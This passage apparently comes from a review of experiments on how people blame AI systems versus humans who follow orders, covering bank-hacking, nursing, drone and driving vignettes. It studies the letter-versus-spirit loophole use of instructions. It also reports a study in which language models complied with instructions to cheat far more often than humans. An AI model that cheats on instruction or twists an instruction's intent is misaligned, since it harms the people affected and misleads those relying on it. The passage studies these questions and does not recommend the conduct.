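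### Autonomy as an explanation

Carro and Lagnado attribute the pattern to perceived autonomy. They suggest that people see an AI under orders as having little choice, whereas a human given the same order could have refused. A human who goes ahead anyway probably shares the instructor's aim, while the AI may have no aim beyond doing as it was told.

They connect this to the psychologist Mark Alicke's culpable control model, in which people blame someone according to how much control that person had over a harm. Control includes whether the person acted freely, how much the act contributed to the harm, and whether the person wanted and expected it. The AI and the human both carry out the hack, so they contribute equally to the harm. When acting on an order, the two seem to differ in how freely they act, and probably in what they want.

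An AI that does whatever its user orders resembles a mechanism that predictably transmits the user's influence, so people trace the harm back to the user. The causal link between the user and the harm is weaker when the AI picks its own means. Carro and Lagnado contrast their result with earlier work by Cheung and colleagues, in which one human instigated an act and another carried it out, and participants generally treated the one who carried it out as the cause.

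Some evidence suggests that humans are more likely than machines to refuse. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, people wrote instructions for human and machine agents in a task where the agents could cheat. When the instructions asked for full cheating, the machines overwhelmingly complied. The humans were much more likely to refuse and report honestly, even though they earned money for complying. Two of the models that complied, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, date from 2024, and newer models may refuse more often. Still, a participant could reasonably think that Henry could have refused the order and that the AI probably wouldn't have.

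The evidence for this explanation is incomplete, though. Carro and Lagnado acknowledge that they didn't measure perceived control, so nobody knows whether the participants who blamed the AI least were those who thought it had no choice. In the first study, only 20% of participants' written explanations mentioned autonomy, while 26% mentioned intent or foresight.

A bigger problem for the perceived-autonomy explanation is that a 20-point gap remains when the instruction gives only the goal. According to Carro and Lagnado, the AI and the human have the same kinds of control in that case, because each chooses to commit the crime. If perceived autonomy explained the whole gap, the gap should close, but it only halves.

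Participants may not have believed that the AI chose anything, even though they read that it had decided "autonomously". They may also have thought that software can't deserve as much blame as a person, however freely it acts. In cases of technical compliance, stronger evidence that an AI understood the request and twisted it should raise blame if people doubt that it made a real choice, but should make little difference if they think software can't be fully to blame.

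### How far this is technical compliance

When Henry asks only for money, the AI satisfies the letter of his request, since he wanted money quickly and the AI got it. It presumably defeats the spirit, because most people who ask an assistant for money don't want stolen money. But participants had to infer this themselves, because nothing in the story indicates how Henry would have felt about a robbery.

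The AI also commits a serious crime against strangers. Participants could blame it for theft without considering how it interpreted the instruction, which makes the case more like Finn's stolen packages than Omar's ball game. Participants expected Finn to get almost no benefit from following his friend's wording, and there is little reason to expect the AI to get more.

The version with the explicit order is a useful baseline because the executor does exactly what the instructor means. With that baseline, the experiment compares full compliance with something close to technical compliance, for the same crime. The AI received 26 points more blame when it came up with the crime than when it carried out Henry's wishes. Some of that difference may instead come from how the instructor is described, since a villainous instructor could make any executor look better. The order version describes Henry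 as "a malicious user", and the order version with the roles swapped describes the AI as "rogue". The goal-only versions use neither label.

The executor doesn't refuse in any version of the story, so there is no score for open refusal. Without one, we can't calculate leniency toward technical compliance for either agent, or compare the two. Adding a refusal to this story wouldn't solve the problem. An AI that declined to make money for Henry would hurt nobody, and one that declined to rob a bank would deserve credit. Both would probably get far less blame than the AI that hacked the accounts, so the leniency score would be strongly negative. A useful test needs an instruction that the agent ought to follow, so that refusing is a fault.

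### What else changed when the roles swapped

The AI hacker always gets its instruction from a human, and the human hacker always gets theirs from an AI, so the 20- and 40-point gaps could partly reflect who gave the instruction.

*Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (2025) reports an experiment in which participants could punish people who had behaved selfishly after receiving advice. Participants saw those who had followed a human's advice as less responsible than those who had followed an AI's, though they punished both equally. If instructions work like advice, a human hacker with a human instructor might have scored below 87, which would shrink the 40-point gap. We can't estimate by how much, because the experiment measured responsibility and punishment instead of blame, and selfish behavior is very different from hacking bank accounts.

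The gap could also be too large if people blame a human instructor for some of what they would otherwise blame on the AI. There is less evidence of this. When Carro and Lagnado added a careless developer to the AI stories in a later study, blame for the AI hardly changed, at 49 with the order and 68 without it. Testing stories with two humans and stories with two separate AI systems would show how much the instructor matters.

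The people who judged the AI executor and those who judged the human executor were also in different studies, and weren't randomly assigned between them. The first group, from the second study, averaged 38 years old, while the other group, from the third, averaged 45. Age is unlikely to explain much of the gap, because participants in the developer study averaged 46 and blamed the AI about as much as the younger group did. The 26- and 7-point reductions don't depend on comparing people across studies, since each comes from comparing groups within a single study.

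Some of the reported numbers also don't add up. A paired test on $n$ people has $n - 1$ degrees of freedom. The third study lists 78 and 82 participants in its two groups, but its paired tests have 81 and 85 degrees of freedom, which would mean 82 and 86 people. The second study recruited 159 people but lists groups that total 162. The tests that compare the two studies fit the stated group sizes to within one person, and the average blame reported for each executor varies by less than a point between parts of the paper. Errors of this size couldn't produce a 20-point gap, but they are a reason not to rely on the decimal places.

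The main limit of this evidence is that it all comes from one kind of crime, and results differ in other settings. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026), a paper on mock jurors, cites one driving study in which people blamed the automated member of a team less when both drivers made mistakes, and another in which they blamed automated drivers more than human ones. The bank stories are therefore decent evidence that people can blame an AI less than a person for meeting a goal in the same harmful way, but weak evidence of whether they would blame an AI more or less, and by how much, for twisting an instruction without breaking any law.

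## A nurse and a drone pilot under orders, human and machine

People seem to excuse a human more than a machine for following orders from a doctor or a military commander. In one set of experiments, people approved of a human nurse more than a robot nurse for forcing medicine on an unwilling patient at a doctor's instruction. In another, they blamed a human drone pilot more for cancelling a strike than for launching it, but blamed an AI about equally for either. The bank stories seem to contradict this, because an explicit order reduced blame by 26 points for the AI and only 7 for the human. The conflict may be largely due to differences in what the researchers compared.

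### The nurse and the unwilling patient

*Moral psychology of nursing robots* (Laakasuo, Palomäki and colleagues, 2023) sets its story in a Finnish hospital in 2035. Lena is either an experienced nurse or an advanced nursing robot, and her job is to follow the chief physician's instructions. A patient in involuntary treatment refuses medicine. The physician has told Lena that the patient must take it, but Lena knows, from experience or from a database, that the patient could do without it. She forces the patient to take the medicine in one ending, and disobeys and respects the patient's wishes in the other.

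Participants rated ten statements about Lena's conduct, such as that it was morally right, necessary or inhumane, on a scale from 1 to 7. The researchers combined the ratings into one approval score. The four experiments had 1,884 participants after exclusions, although the paper's abstract gives a total of 2,150.

| What the experiment varied | Participants | How much less people approved of the robot for using force |
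|---|---|---|
| Only the nurse and the decision | 135 | 0.97 |
| Competence | 981 | 0.58 if competent, 0.68 if incompetent |
| What happened to the patient | 268 | 0.56 if the patient lived, 0.70 if the patient died |
| Whether the doctor was human or an AI | 500 | 1.44 as published, probably about 0.72 |

The last gap looks about twice as large as the others, but this is probably an artefact. Dividing a gap by the square root of its F statistic gives its standard error:

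$$SE_{\text{competent}} = \frac{0.58}{\sqrt{17.41}} \approx 0.14 \qquad SE_{\text{doctor}} = \frac{1.44}{\sqrt{25.34}} \approx 0.29$$

Both comparisons involved groups of roughly 125 people, so the two errors should be similar. The most likely explanation for the discrepancy is that the calculation added the gap under a human doctor to the gap under an AI doctor instead of averaging them. Halving the figure makes it consistent with the rest.

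The competence experiment tested whether people disapproved of the robot because they assumed it was bad at its job. Some participants read that colleagues praised Lena's precision, and others read that she made constant mistakes. In both cases, participants approved of the robot less than the human. In the next experiment, the patient either stayed the same or died the following day of a sudden illness, with no stated link to anything Lena had done. The death lowered approval of both nurses, but the gap between them remained.

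The final experiment replaced the human doctor with an AI in half the stories. Laakasuo and colleagues found no sign that people objected to machines giving orders to machines, which should have made the robot fare worst under the AI doctor (p = .80 for the relevant interaction). People did approve more of disobedience when the doctor was an AI, and most of all when a robot disobeyed.

Across these experiments, participants generally preferred the nurse who left the patient alone, and this preference was much stronger when the nurse was a robot. In the first experiment, people rated the human and robot nurses about equally for disobeying, so nearly all of the 0.97-point gap came from how they judged obedience. The preference reversed for some human nurses. Participants approved of an incompetent human nurse 0.35 points more for obeying than for disobeying, and another experiment with 403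 people found the same reversal for a human nurse whose colleagues disliked her.

Laakasuo and colleagues suggest that people don't trust an incompetent nurse's judgment and would rather she follow the doctor's. That explanation is plausible, but it should also apply to a robot that keeps making mistakes, and the reversal didn't appear for robots. Obedience can apparently make up for poor judgment in a human but not in a robot.

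The wording of the stories may have contributed to the gap. The human nurse "decides" what to do, while the robot "calculates" that one option is better, which could make forced treatment sound colder. But the robot also "calculates" when it disobeys, and this didn't lower its rating in the first experiment. The word can therefore explain the gap only if it matters more when the robot uses force.

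### The pilot who cancels the strike

*AI in the Sky* (Malle, Thapa Magar and Scheutz, 2017) reports three surveys about a military dilemma. A human drone pilot, an autonomous drone or an AI agent can launch a missile at a terrorist compound and risk killing a child, or cancel the strike and risk a terrorist attack. Participants judged the decision and how much blame the decision-maker deserved.

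Many people didn't want to make moral judgments about the machines. Seventy-two percent were comfortable judging the AI, and only 51% the drone. Gall and Stanton (2024), in *Low-rank human-like agents are trusted more and blamed less in human-autonomy teaming*, relay the researchers' suggestion that the word "drone" brings to mind a passive metal device. Among those who were comfortable making moral judgments, more than 80% said the agent should launch, whether it was human or machine.

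These participants held humans and machines to the same standard but blamed them differently. They blamed the human pilot more for cancelling the strike than for launching it, but blamed the machines about equally for both. Laakasuo (2023), in *Moral Uncanny Valley revisited*, adds that the AI was blamed less than the pilot for disobeying the order to strike. Gall and Stanton describe the pilot's extra blame for cancelling as large, but Laakasuo's review says only that there was more blame, so the direction of the result is more reliable than its size.

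Malle and colleagues explain the difference by the agents' place in a social structure. A pilot who launches can appeal to the superiors who ordered the strike and share in the decision, while a pilot who cancels breaks the chain of command and has to justify that alone. In their account, people are less likely to see an AI as part of that chain. If so, the commanders' orders do little to justify an AI's decision to launch, and people don't see its decision to cancel as disloyal.

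Some evidence supports this account. Participants explained and justified the human's and the machines' decisions differently. According to Laakasuo and colleagues, the difference in blame also shrank when Malle's team freed both agents from their superiors' orders. This would be expected if people blame the pilot less for launching under orders and more for cancelling against them.

People distinguish between a machine's good and bad decisions in a dilemma without orders. In *Which Robot Am I Thinking About?* (Malle, Scheutz and colleagues, 2016), a repairman or a repair robot in a coal mine can let a runaway train kill four miners, or divert it so that it kills one. People blamed the human more for diverting the train and the robot more for leaving it alone. The similar blame for both drone decisions therefore needs a more specific explanation than a general failure to make that distinction.

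The mine experiments show that people can judge humans and machines differently even when nobody has given an order, so obedience may not fully explain the nurse and drone results. However, the mine effect appeared only when illustrations showed a mechanical-looking robot, not a humanoid one.

### An order as an excuse and as a justification

Laakasuo and colleagues describe their findings as both in line with and opposite to those of Malle and colleagues, and both descriptions make sense. Most people wanted the pilot to follow the order, but they generally wanted the nurse to disobey. In both cases, though, obeying had a more favorable effect on judgments of the human than of the machine. It reduced blame for the human pilot but not for the AI, and it lowered approval of the robot nurse more than approval of the human nurse.

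The nurse experiments and the main comparison in the drone experiments included the order in every version and varied whether the nurse or pilot obeyed it. The bank experiments instead held the crime fixed and varied whether the instructor had asked for it.

| | Held fixed | Varied | Who gained more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank | The hack | Whether someone ordered it | AI |
| Nurse | The order | Whether the nurse obeyed | Human |
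| Drone | The order | Whether the agent obeyed | Human |

These comparisons correspond to two quantities. Using $B$ for blame again, the first is how much an order excuses a given act, and the second is how much better it is to obey the order than to disobey it:

$$E(\text{agent}) = B(\text{act, unordered}) - B(\text{act, ordered})$$

$$O(\text{agent}) = B(\text{disobeys}) - B(\text{obeys})$$

In the bank stories, $E$ was larger for the AI. In the drone stories, $O$ was positive for the human and near zero for the AI. $E$ and $O$ need not agree, because $O$ depends on the blame for disobeying, which the bank experiments didn't measure, and $E$ depends on the blame for acting without an order, which the nurse experiments didn't measure.

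People may plausibly judge humans and machines under orders differently because an order can justify an act or excuse it. A justification makes the act right, or at least less wrong, while an excuse leaves it wrong but lowers the fault of whoever did it. A commander's order may justify a pilot's strike because the pilot belongs to an institution that can legitimately make such decisions. An order to rob a bank justifies nothing, but it can partly excuse whoever carries it out if they had little choice. People may think that machines have less choice than humans and less standing in institutions. If so, they would excuse machines more than humans for following orders, but see the machines' acts as less justified.

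This reading is an inference from separate experiments, and one result counts against it. People blame the AI that launches the missile no less than the AI that cancels, but they would blame it less if they thought a machine under orders had little choice. One possible explanation is that the drone and nurse stories present the machine as choosing between obeying and refusing, and the robot nurse even works out which is better. In the bank story with the explicit order, the AI just carries out the instruction. People may not excuse a machine that visibly could have refused, yet still not see its obedience as justified in the way they see the pilot's. Nobody has tested this by telling the same story with and without the machine's deliberation.

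### Other ways to explain the conflict

Approval and blame are different measures, which could explain part of the nurse result. Someone can find a robot's conduct inhumane without thinking the robot is at fault. Laakasuo and colleagues' interviews with 30 residents of Finnish care homes, aged 69 to 97, suggest that many people think this way. An anthropologist read the residents the story in which the robot uses force. They reacted mostly with aversion and fear, and some were so troubled by the patient's loss of autonomy that they forgot a robot was involved.

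Asked who was responsible, two thirds of the interviewees named the doctor or whoever had programmed the robot. Many were unsure who was ultimately responsible but were adamant that the robot wasn't. When asked to imagine a human nurse instead, about half held the nurse responsible, although they still considered the doctor highly responsible. Participants in the experiments approved of the robot less than the human, but interviewees held the human nurse more responsible than the robot. The interview finding fits the bank results.

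These interviews can't establish the pattern for people in general, because the group was small and never heard the version in which the nurse disobeys. A difference in measures could reconcile the nurse experiments with the bank experiments, but it can't explain the drone result, because Malle and colleagues asked directly about blame.

The legitimacy of the order could explain all three results, if a legitimate order mainly reduces blame for humans and a criminal order mainly reduces it for machines. A doctor may decide on a patient's treatment and a commander may order a strike, but nobody has the authority to order a theft. The experiments differ in too many other ways to confirm this explanation, including the harm, the scale and the participants. A direct test would keep the act the same and vary only whether the person ordering it had the right to do so.

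Who gives the order may also matter. The human hacker took orders from an AI, and people may think an AI's orders have little influence on a human. The nurse experiments give this some support, since participants approved more of disobedience when the doctor was an AI. The 7-point reduction for the human hacker might therefore underestimate how much an order from another person would excuse him. However, replacing the human doctor with an AI didn't detectably change the gap between the two nurses.

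Finally, Laakasuo and colleagues describe the nurse as ordered to medicate the patient by force, but in the printed stories the doctor says only that the patient must take the medicine. Lena chooses to use force. This makes the nurse more like the AI that hacks a bank after Henry asks for money than the AI that he tells to hack it. Some participants may have blamed the robot for how it carried out the order rather than for obeying it. One care-home resident, aged 73, said a human nurse could go back to the doctor, "asking what they meant by that order". Her remark suggests that one thing people find lacking in the robot is the ability to find out what the instructor intended.

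### Doing as told, in letter or in spirit

In the experiments, the nurse and the pilot either do what the superior wants or openly refuse. The experiments don't include technical compliance, where someone follows the wording of an order but defeats its intent, though they can still suggest how much a machine might gain from it.

Suppose that blame for a loophole falls somewhere between blame for obeying and blame for refusing, as expected trouble did in the stories about Omar and Finn. Leniency toward technical compliance, $L$, then can't exceed the whole distance between the two:

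$$0 \le L(\text{agent}) \le O(\text{agent})$$

In the drone stories that distance is close to zero for the AI, so it would gain almost nothing by technically complying instead of refusing, while the human pilot could gain something. People would therefore be less lenient toward technical compliance by an AI than by a person, even though they blame the AI less for refusing. This inference depends on where the loophole falls, which nobody has measured for either agent.

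The nurse stories are less useful here because many participants admired the refusal. A nurse who puts the tablet in the patient's mouth and looks away while he spits it out has arguably followed the letter of the doctor's instruction, but she has also done roughly what those participants wanted. If they approved of her, it could be because they cared about the patient rather than because she followed the instruction literally.

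In the published drone stories, the pilot who launches the missile follows both the letter and the spirit of his order, so his lower blame could come from either. A different story could separate the two by having a pilot who is told to fire a missile fire it into an empty field beside the compound. If people blame pilots less for literally doing as ordered, they should blame this pilot somewhat less too. If they blame pilots less for serving the purpose of the people who gave the order, he should get no such reduction, and perhaps as much blame as the pilot who cancels.

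## Two sets of experiments that disagree on whether machines are blamed less for the same violation

People may blame loophole use partly because it defies whoever gave the instruction, apart from any damage it does. Many people don't seem to see defiance in a machine. In *Perceptions of Violations by Artificial and Human Actors across Moral Foundations* (Maninger and Shank, 2022), 56% of responses classified descriptions of people snubbing a boss as a wrong against authority, but only 21% did so when a machine snubbed its user. Participants also blamed machines much less than humans across all the wrongs in the study.

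Meier, Wylie and Laham (2025), in *Who's to Blame?*, found instead that blame in their experiments depended on whether an agent had violated a norm, with no detectable difference between human and machine violators.

### Human wrongs rewritten for machines

Maninger and Shank used moral foundations theory, which sorts moral violations into six domains: harm, unfairness, betrayal, subversion, degradation and oppression. Subversion means disrupting a hierarchy or ignoring one's role in it. They took 18 one-sentence stories about human wrongdoers from a set Clifford and colleagues published in 2015 and replaced each human with a robot, an app or another machine.

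In Maninger and Shank's first study, 135 participants each rated six machine stories, one per domain, on five-point scales. Maninger and Shank compared these ratings with Clifford's older data on the human stories. The humans' acts received slightly higher wrongness ratings than the machines' (3.60 against 3.37), but Clifford's team hadn't asked about blame.

Some of the paired stories were also quite different. In one original human story, a morgue employee eats pizza off a dead body, while in the machine version a robot leaves its spare battery on the body to charge. For the second study, Maninger and Shank therefore rewrote the human stories to match the machine ones, so that a person leaves the battery on the body. They randomly assigned 281 participants to read about either humans or machines.

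The human and machine versions in the new pairs were closely matched. In one subversion story, someone turns their back on a boss who is questioning their work and walks off, and in the machine version a robot does the same to its user.

Average blame was 3.88 for humans and 2.34 for machines, although their acts were rated almost equally wrong, at 3.56 for humans and 3.41 for machines. If the scales run from 1 to 5, then on a 100-point scale the gap in blame is about 38 points and the gap in wrongness about 4. The blame gap is close to the 40 points that Carro and Lagnado found for hacking a bank under orders.

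The table gives results by domain. The last column gives the regression coefficient for being a machine, adjusted for how wrong the act seemed and for participants' beliefs about the agent's intentions, reasons, responsibility and ability to change the outcome. A negative number means that participants blamed the machine less than a human they rated the same on those measures.

| Domain | Put a human's act in this domain | Put a machine's act in this domain | Adjusted effect of being a machine on blame |
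|---|---|---|---|
| Harm | 69% | 65% | −0.05 |
| Unfairness | 77% | 71% | +0.13 |
| Betrayal | 49% | 44% | −0.12 |
| Subversion | 56% | 21% | −0.08 |
| Degradation | 50% | 43% | 0.00 |
| Oppression | 53% | 34% | −0.01 |

Only the coefficients for unfairness and betrayal are statistically significant. Before the adjustment, Maninger and Shank report that participants blamed machines less than humans across the domains. Their conclusion that people blame machines as much as humans for direct harm therefore applies only when participants see the two as alike in the respects adjusted for.

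Over all domains together, the adjusted coefficient is −0.072. To compare it with the unadjusted gap, we can convert the published $t$ statistic for that gap into a correlation between being a machine and receiving blame:

$$r = \frac{t}{\sqrt{t^2 + df}} = \frac{21.48}{\sqrt{21.48^2 + 1589}} \approx 0.47$$

The correlation is negative because machines were blamed less. The adjustment shrinks the gap by about 85%, from 1.54 points on the five-point scale to roughly 0.23, so most of the gap is associated with beliefs about what the agent could do and whether it meant to do it.

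The results for unfairness and betrayal may contain an error. The published regressions list 280 ratings for unfairness and 378 for betrayal, but four of the stories concerned unfairness and only three concerned betrayal, so the counts appear to be swapped. The findings are unaffected if only the counts were swapped. But if the entire columns were swapped, machines received more blame than comparable humans for betrayal and less for unfairness, which would remove some of the support for Maninger and Shank's argument that machines escape blame for relational wrongs.

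### Whether people see a machine as defying anyone

People might classify fewer machine snubs as subversion simply because they find them trivial. This is part of the explanation, since 39% of responses to the machine versions said there was nothing wrong, compared with 18% for the human versions. But the difference remains among responses that did find something wrong:

$$\frac{20.7}{100 - 39.1} \approx 34\% \text{ for machines} \qquad \frac{56.4}{100 - 18.1} \approx 69\% \text{ for humans}$$

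Many participants objected to the machine's behaviour but classified it as some other kind of wrong. The result for machines was similar in the first study, where 19% chose subversion.

Maninger and Shank explain this by distinguishing agent-neutral from agent-relative wrongs. An agent-neutral wrong is bad because of its outcome, whoever causes it, while an agent-relative wrong breaches an obligation that comes from the agent's position, such as an employee's duty to a boss. Machines rarely have such positions, so people may not think machines have those duties. Maninger and Shank connect this to the extra blame for the drone pilot who cancelled the strike.

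The results for betrayal fit this explanation less well. Betrayal is also agent-relative, yet participants were about as likely to see betrayal when a robot mascot booed its own school's team as when a human mascot did. The gap appeared for subversion and oppression, the two domains most concerned with hierarchy. People may accept that a machine can be on somebody's side but have more trouble seeing it as somebody's subordinate.

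The evidence on subversion comes from only two stories, because Maninger and Shank dropped a third after people found nothing wrong with its human version. The machine versions of both stories also replace the boss with a user. A boss has authority over an employee, but a user may only have bought the device, so some of the difference in blame could come from the weaker relationship. A robot employee with a human boss would have made a fairer comparison. In one of the stories, a smart home system turns up the television while its user talks about his military service, which many people would presumably take for a malfunction.

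Neither story includes an instruction. People might see more defiance in a machine that twists a request, because that is a more direct affront than turning one's back. They might also see less, if they think following the literal words is just what machines do.

### A human and a machine in the same incident

Meier and colleagues' paper, dated 16 June 2025, reports three studies with 628 participants in total. The vignettes described a human and a machine acting autonomously, each contributing independently to a harmful outcome in driving, medicine or war. Some agents violated a norm and others conformed to it.

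In the first two studies, participants blamed violators more than conformers, and this effect did not differ between humans and machines. In the third, more blame for one agent meant less blame for the other, regardless of which was human. Meier and colleagues conclude that people hold machines to the same moral standards as humans when they perceive the machines as autonomous.

The comparison in the first two studies is different from the one that Maninger and Shank made. Let $V$ be the amount of blame that violating a norm adds:

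$$V(\text{agent}) = B(\text{agent, violates}) - B(\text{agent, conforms})$$

The agent difference for a violation, $D$, then has two parts:

$$D = [B(\text{AI, conforms}) - B(\text{human, conforms})] + [V(\text{AI}) - V(\text{human})]$$

If violations add equal blame for both agents, the second bracket is zero, but $D$ can still be nonzero. Suppose a human gets 30 points of blame for conforming and 70 for violating, while a machine gets 10 and 50. The violation adds 40 points for each, but the machine still gets 20 points less than the human. Meier and colleagues' wider claim, that blame tracked violations "rather than agent identity", requires both brackets to be zero.

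A failure to find a difference is also weaker than evidence that there is none. The three studies averaged about 209 participants. As an illustration, suppose a study divides 209 people evenly among four groups, with a human or a machine that violates or conforms, and that blame has a standard deviation of 25 points. The standard error of $V(\text{AI}) - V(\text{human})$ is then

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{4 \times 25^2}{52}} \approx 6.9$$

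A 95% confidence interval would extend nearly 14 points either way, so a study like this could easily miss a real difference of 10 points. Studies in which each participant judges several cases can be much more precise. But to show that people treat the two agents alike, researchers need an interval narrow enough to rule out any difference that would matter.

Neither point fully resolves the conflict. A 38-point gap is hard to miss even in a small study, so the two teams' machines, stories or participants probably differed in some way that affects blame.

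### What could produce the disagreement

Perceived autonomy is the most promising explanation for the disagreement. Meier and colleagues wrote about machines that act autonomously, while Maninger and Shank's machines included a weight-loss kiosk and an automated voting booth. Participants rated the latter machines' ability to change the outcome at 2.01 out of 4, compared with 3.60 for humans. The regression is consistent with this explanation, since most of the gap in blame disappears between machines and humans that participants saw as similar. If so, the two papers largely agree about machines that people believe could have acted otherwise.

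But statistical adjustment can't show that making a machine more autonomous would close the gap. Participants rated blame before ability, so someone who had just given a kiosk little blame may have rated its ability low to stay consistent. In several domains, greater ability also raised blame less for machines than for humans. And in the bank stories, letting the AI choose the crime on its own only halved the gap.

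The averages may also conceal two groups of people. *Blaming Humans and Machines* (2023) found that some participants consider AI systems unsuitable targets for blame and don't blame them, while the others blame them as much as anyone else. If $q$ is the proportion of people who accept a machine as a target, and the rest give it the lowest score, average blame on a five-point scale is

$$B(\text{AI}) = q \times B(\text{human}) + (1 - q) \times 1$$

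Maninger and Shank's averages give $q \approx 0.47$. We would expect this result if slightly under half the participants judged machines exactly as they judged humans and the rest refused to blame machines at all. Real answers surely don't divide so neatly, but a story that led more people to accept that a machine can be blamed could remove most of the gap without changing anyone's standards. The autonomous machines in Meier and colleagues' experiments may have had this effect.

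Another possibility is that people judge a machine differently when a human is involved in the same incident. Awad, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, asked participants about a pedestrian killed by a car under the shared control of a human and a machine. When only one of them made a mistake, participants blamed that one more, whether it was the human or the machine. When both made mistakes, participants blamed the machine less. People may therefore treat humans and machines equally in a shared incident if only one of them erred, because the error gives an obvious reason to blame that one more.

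Sharing an incident with a human doesn't by itself stop an AI from being blamed less. In Shank, DeSanti and Maninger's *When Are Artificial Intelligence vs. Human Agents Faulted for Wrongdoing?* (2019), humans either monitored an AI's decisions or received its recommendations, and participants faulted the AI less than the human in both arrangements. But these were unequal partnerships, whereas Meier and colleagues' agents acted independently.

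Separate stories could also have the opposite effect. *The Double Standard of Ownership* suggests that people who see harm look for someone to blame, and may blame an agent if it is the only one available. That would increase blame for Maninger and Shank's machines, which appeared without a human culprit, and make their low scores more surprising. However, after each blame rating, Maninger and Shank invited participants to name anything they blamed more than the agent, which could have reminded people of whoever built or programmed the machine.

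The kind of norm probably matters too. Driving, medicine and war have professional standards, and breaking them can kill people. Maninger and Shank's harm stories were about insults and a dog trainer who jabs a dog, and many of their other stories were about loyalty, decency or respect. People could blame machines and humans equally for a dangerous medical error and still blame machines less for being rude to a boss.

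Studies disagree even about driving. *Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations* reports an experiment in which 198 participants each read six stories about a driver whose mistake caused a crash. Those who read about machine drivers assigned more blame than those who read about humans, in both simple and complex traffic situations. So machines aren't always blamed less when they and humans appear in separate stories, and the two aren't necessarily blamed equally when the norm they violate is about safety.

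*Good Robots, Bad Robots* may help explain part of this disagreement. Banks's results suggest that people may judge behaviour in much the same way whether the agent is a human or a machine, yet expect more of machines. The small gap in wrongness that Maninger and Shank found is consistent with people judging both in similar ways. People may expect the most of machines when they drive, because a driver's job is mostly to avoid mistakes.

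### What each result predicts for technical compliance

Neither team tested technical compliance, so applying their results to it is inference. If Maninger and Shank's results carry over, people should blame an AI considerably less than a person for the same loophole. Using a loophole instead of refusing should also reduce blame less for an AI than for a person.

To see why, suppose that a refusal and a loophole do the same damage, which earns blame $h$. Open refusal adds blame $d$ for defying the instructor. Keeping to the letter removes some of this and leaves a fraction $\lambda$, between 0 and 1. Then

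$$L = (h + d) - (h + \lambda d) = (1 - \lambda)d$$

An agent can gain from keeping to the letter only if people would otherwise blame it for defiance. If people see little defiance in a machine, $d$ is small and so is $L$. If we take the proportions of people who saw subversion as a crude guide, $d$ for an AI would be 20.7/56.4, or about 37%, of what it is for a human, and with the same $\lambda$, $L$ would shrink in the same proportion. Those proportions measure how many people saw defiance, not how much they minded it, so the direction of this prediction deserves more confidence than its size. The drone results are also in the predicted direction.

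Meier and colleagues' results predict no asymmetry. Leniency is the difference between what a refusal and a loophole each add to the blame for complying, because blame for complying cancels out:

$$L(\text{agent}) = V(\text{agent, refusal}) - V(\text{agent, loophole})$$

If each violation adds as much blame for an AI as for a human, people must be equally lenient toward both, even if they blame the AI less overall. If Meier and colleagues are right that identity doesn't matter at all, directly comparing an AI and a human who use the same loophole would also show no difference.

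This prediction assumes that people apply the same norm to both agents. They may instead think that a person asked for a favour should do what the speaker evidently wants, but that a machine should carry out the words. Under those norms, only the person violates a norm by using a loophole. Blame could then track violations perfectly, as Meier and colleagues found, and still fall much more heavily on the person.

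## Whether a machine is thought to know what was meant, and how much that matters

People usually accept that a robot knows about a danger when a story says so, but they still tend to blame it less than a person who knows the same thing. In stories based on real incidents, they often attribute an AI's wrongdoing to its programming. Researchers disagree about whether a machine's state of mind, once people accept that it has one, affects blame less than a person's does.

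Someone who uses a loophole is at fault largely because they know what was meant. An AI could do the same thing and seem merely mistaken, so how much people blame it for technical compliance should depend on what they think it understood.

### A robot that knows its fertilizer pollutes the water

Stuart and Kneer (2021), in *Guilty Artificial Minds*, gave 513 American adults a story about Jarvis, who manages a farming company's potato fields and uses a new fertilizer that pollutes the local groundwater. Jarvis is either an employee, a subcontracting company or an AI robot that can make its own decisions, and either knows about the pollution or doesn't. In the end, either heavy rain dilutes the fertilizer and everyone stays healthy, or the season is dry and many people fall seriously ill. Each participant read one of the 12 versions, with about 43 readers per version.

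Participants rated from 1 to 7 how wrong the action was, how much blame Jarvis deserved, and how far they agreed that Jarvis "knew" and "wanted" the groundwater to be polluted. Stuart and Kneer treat the "knew" rating as their measure of recklessness, which in law means knowingly running a serious risk. They didn't ask separately whether Jarvis was reckless.

The table shows how much each feature of the story affected the ratings. The figures are partial eta squared, the share of variation that a feature accounts for after setting aside what the other features explain:

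$$\eta_p^2 = \frac{SS_{\text{feature}}}{SS_{\text{feature}} + SS_{\text{error}}}$$

Here $SS$ stands for a sum of squares, a standard measure of variation.

| Rating | Human, company or robot | Whether Jarvis knew | Whether people fell ill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jarvis knew (recklessness) | .009 (p = .103) | .574 | .002 |
| Jarvis wanted it | .006 (p = .227) | .132 | .000 |
| Wrongness | .001 (p = .758) | .189 | .018 |
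| Blame | .038 (p < .001) | .219 | .002 |

When the story said that Jarvis knew, average agreement that Jarvis knew was above the midpoint whether Jarvis was a human, a company or a robot. Stuart and Kneer add in an earlier draft that average wrongness ratings were also above the midpoint for every agent that knew, and below it for every agent that didn't.

Participants did, however, blame the robot less than the human and the company in three of the four combinations of knowledge and outcome. In the fourth, where Jarvis didn't know and nobody fell ill, the difference could be chance (p = .098). So when a machine had the same knowledge as a person, people judged its act about as wrong but didn't blame it as much.

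Stuart and Kneer also found that participants blamed the knowing robot less when people fell ill than when nobody did (p = .047). They call this the inverse outcome effect, because people usually get more blame when outcomes are worse. In the version where the robot knew and people fell ill, participants also thought it knew less than the human did (p = .027). Stuart and Kneer suggest that when harm actually occurs, people look for a human to hold responsible. The effect needs replication before anyone relies on it much, because the p-value is so close to .05 and each version had about 43 readers.

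Summaries of this experiment can mislead. Stuart and Kneer write in their discussion that the kind of agent made little difference when nobody was harmed, but their tests show that participants blamed the knowing robot less even then. Their follow-up, *Playing the Blame Game with Robots*, cites the experiment among studies in which people blame AI systems more than humans for the same act, although the result was the reverse.

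### Whether people mean it when they say a robot knows

People say that a phone "thinks" it is in another city without believing that phones think. To find out whether participants were speaking loosely about the robot in the same way, Stuart and Kneer showed them four statements on one screen, saying that Jarvis knew about the pollution, "knew" about it in quotation marks, had information about it, or was aware of it. If people only meant that the robot had the data, they should have preferred the weaker wordings for the robot. They showed no significant preference of this kind (p = .390 for the relevant interaction), and Stuart and Kneer conclude that people really attribute knowledge to robots.

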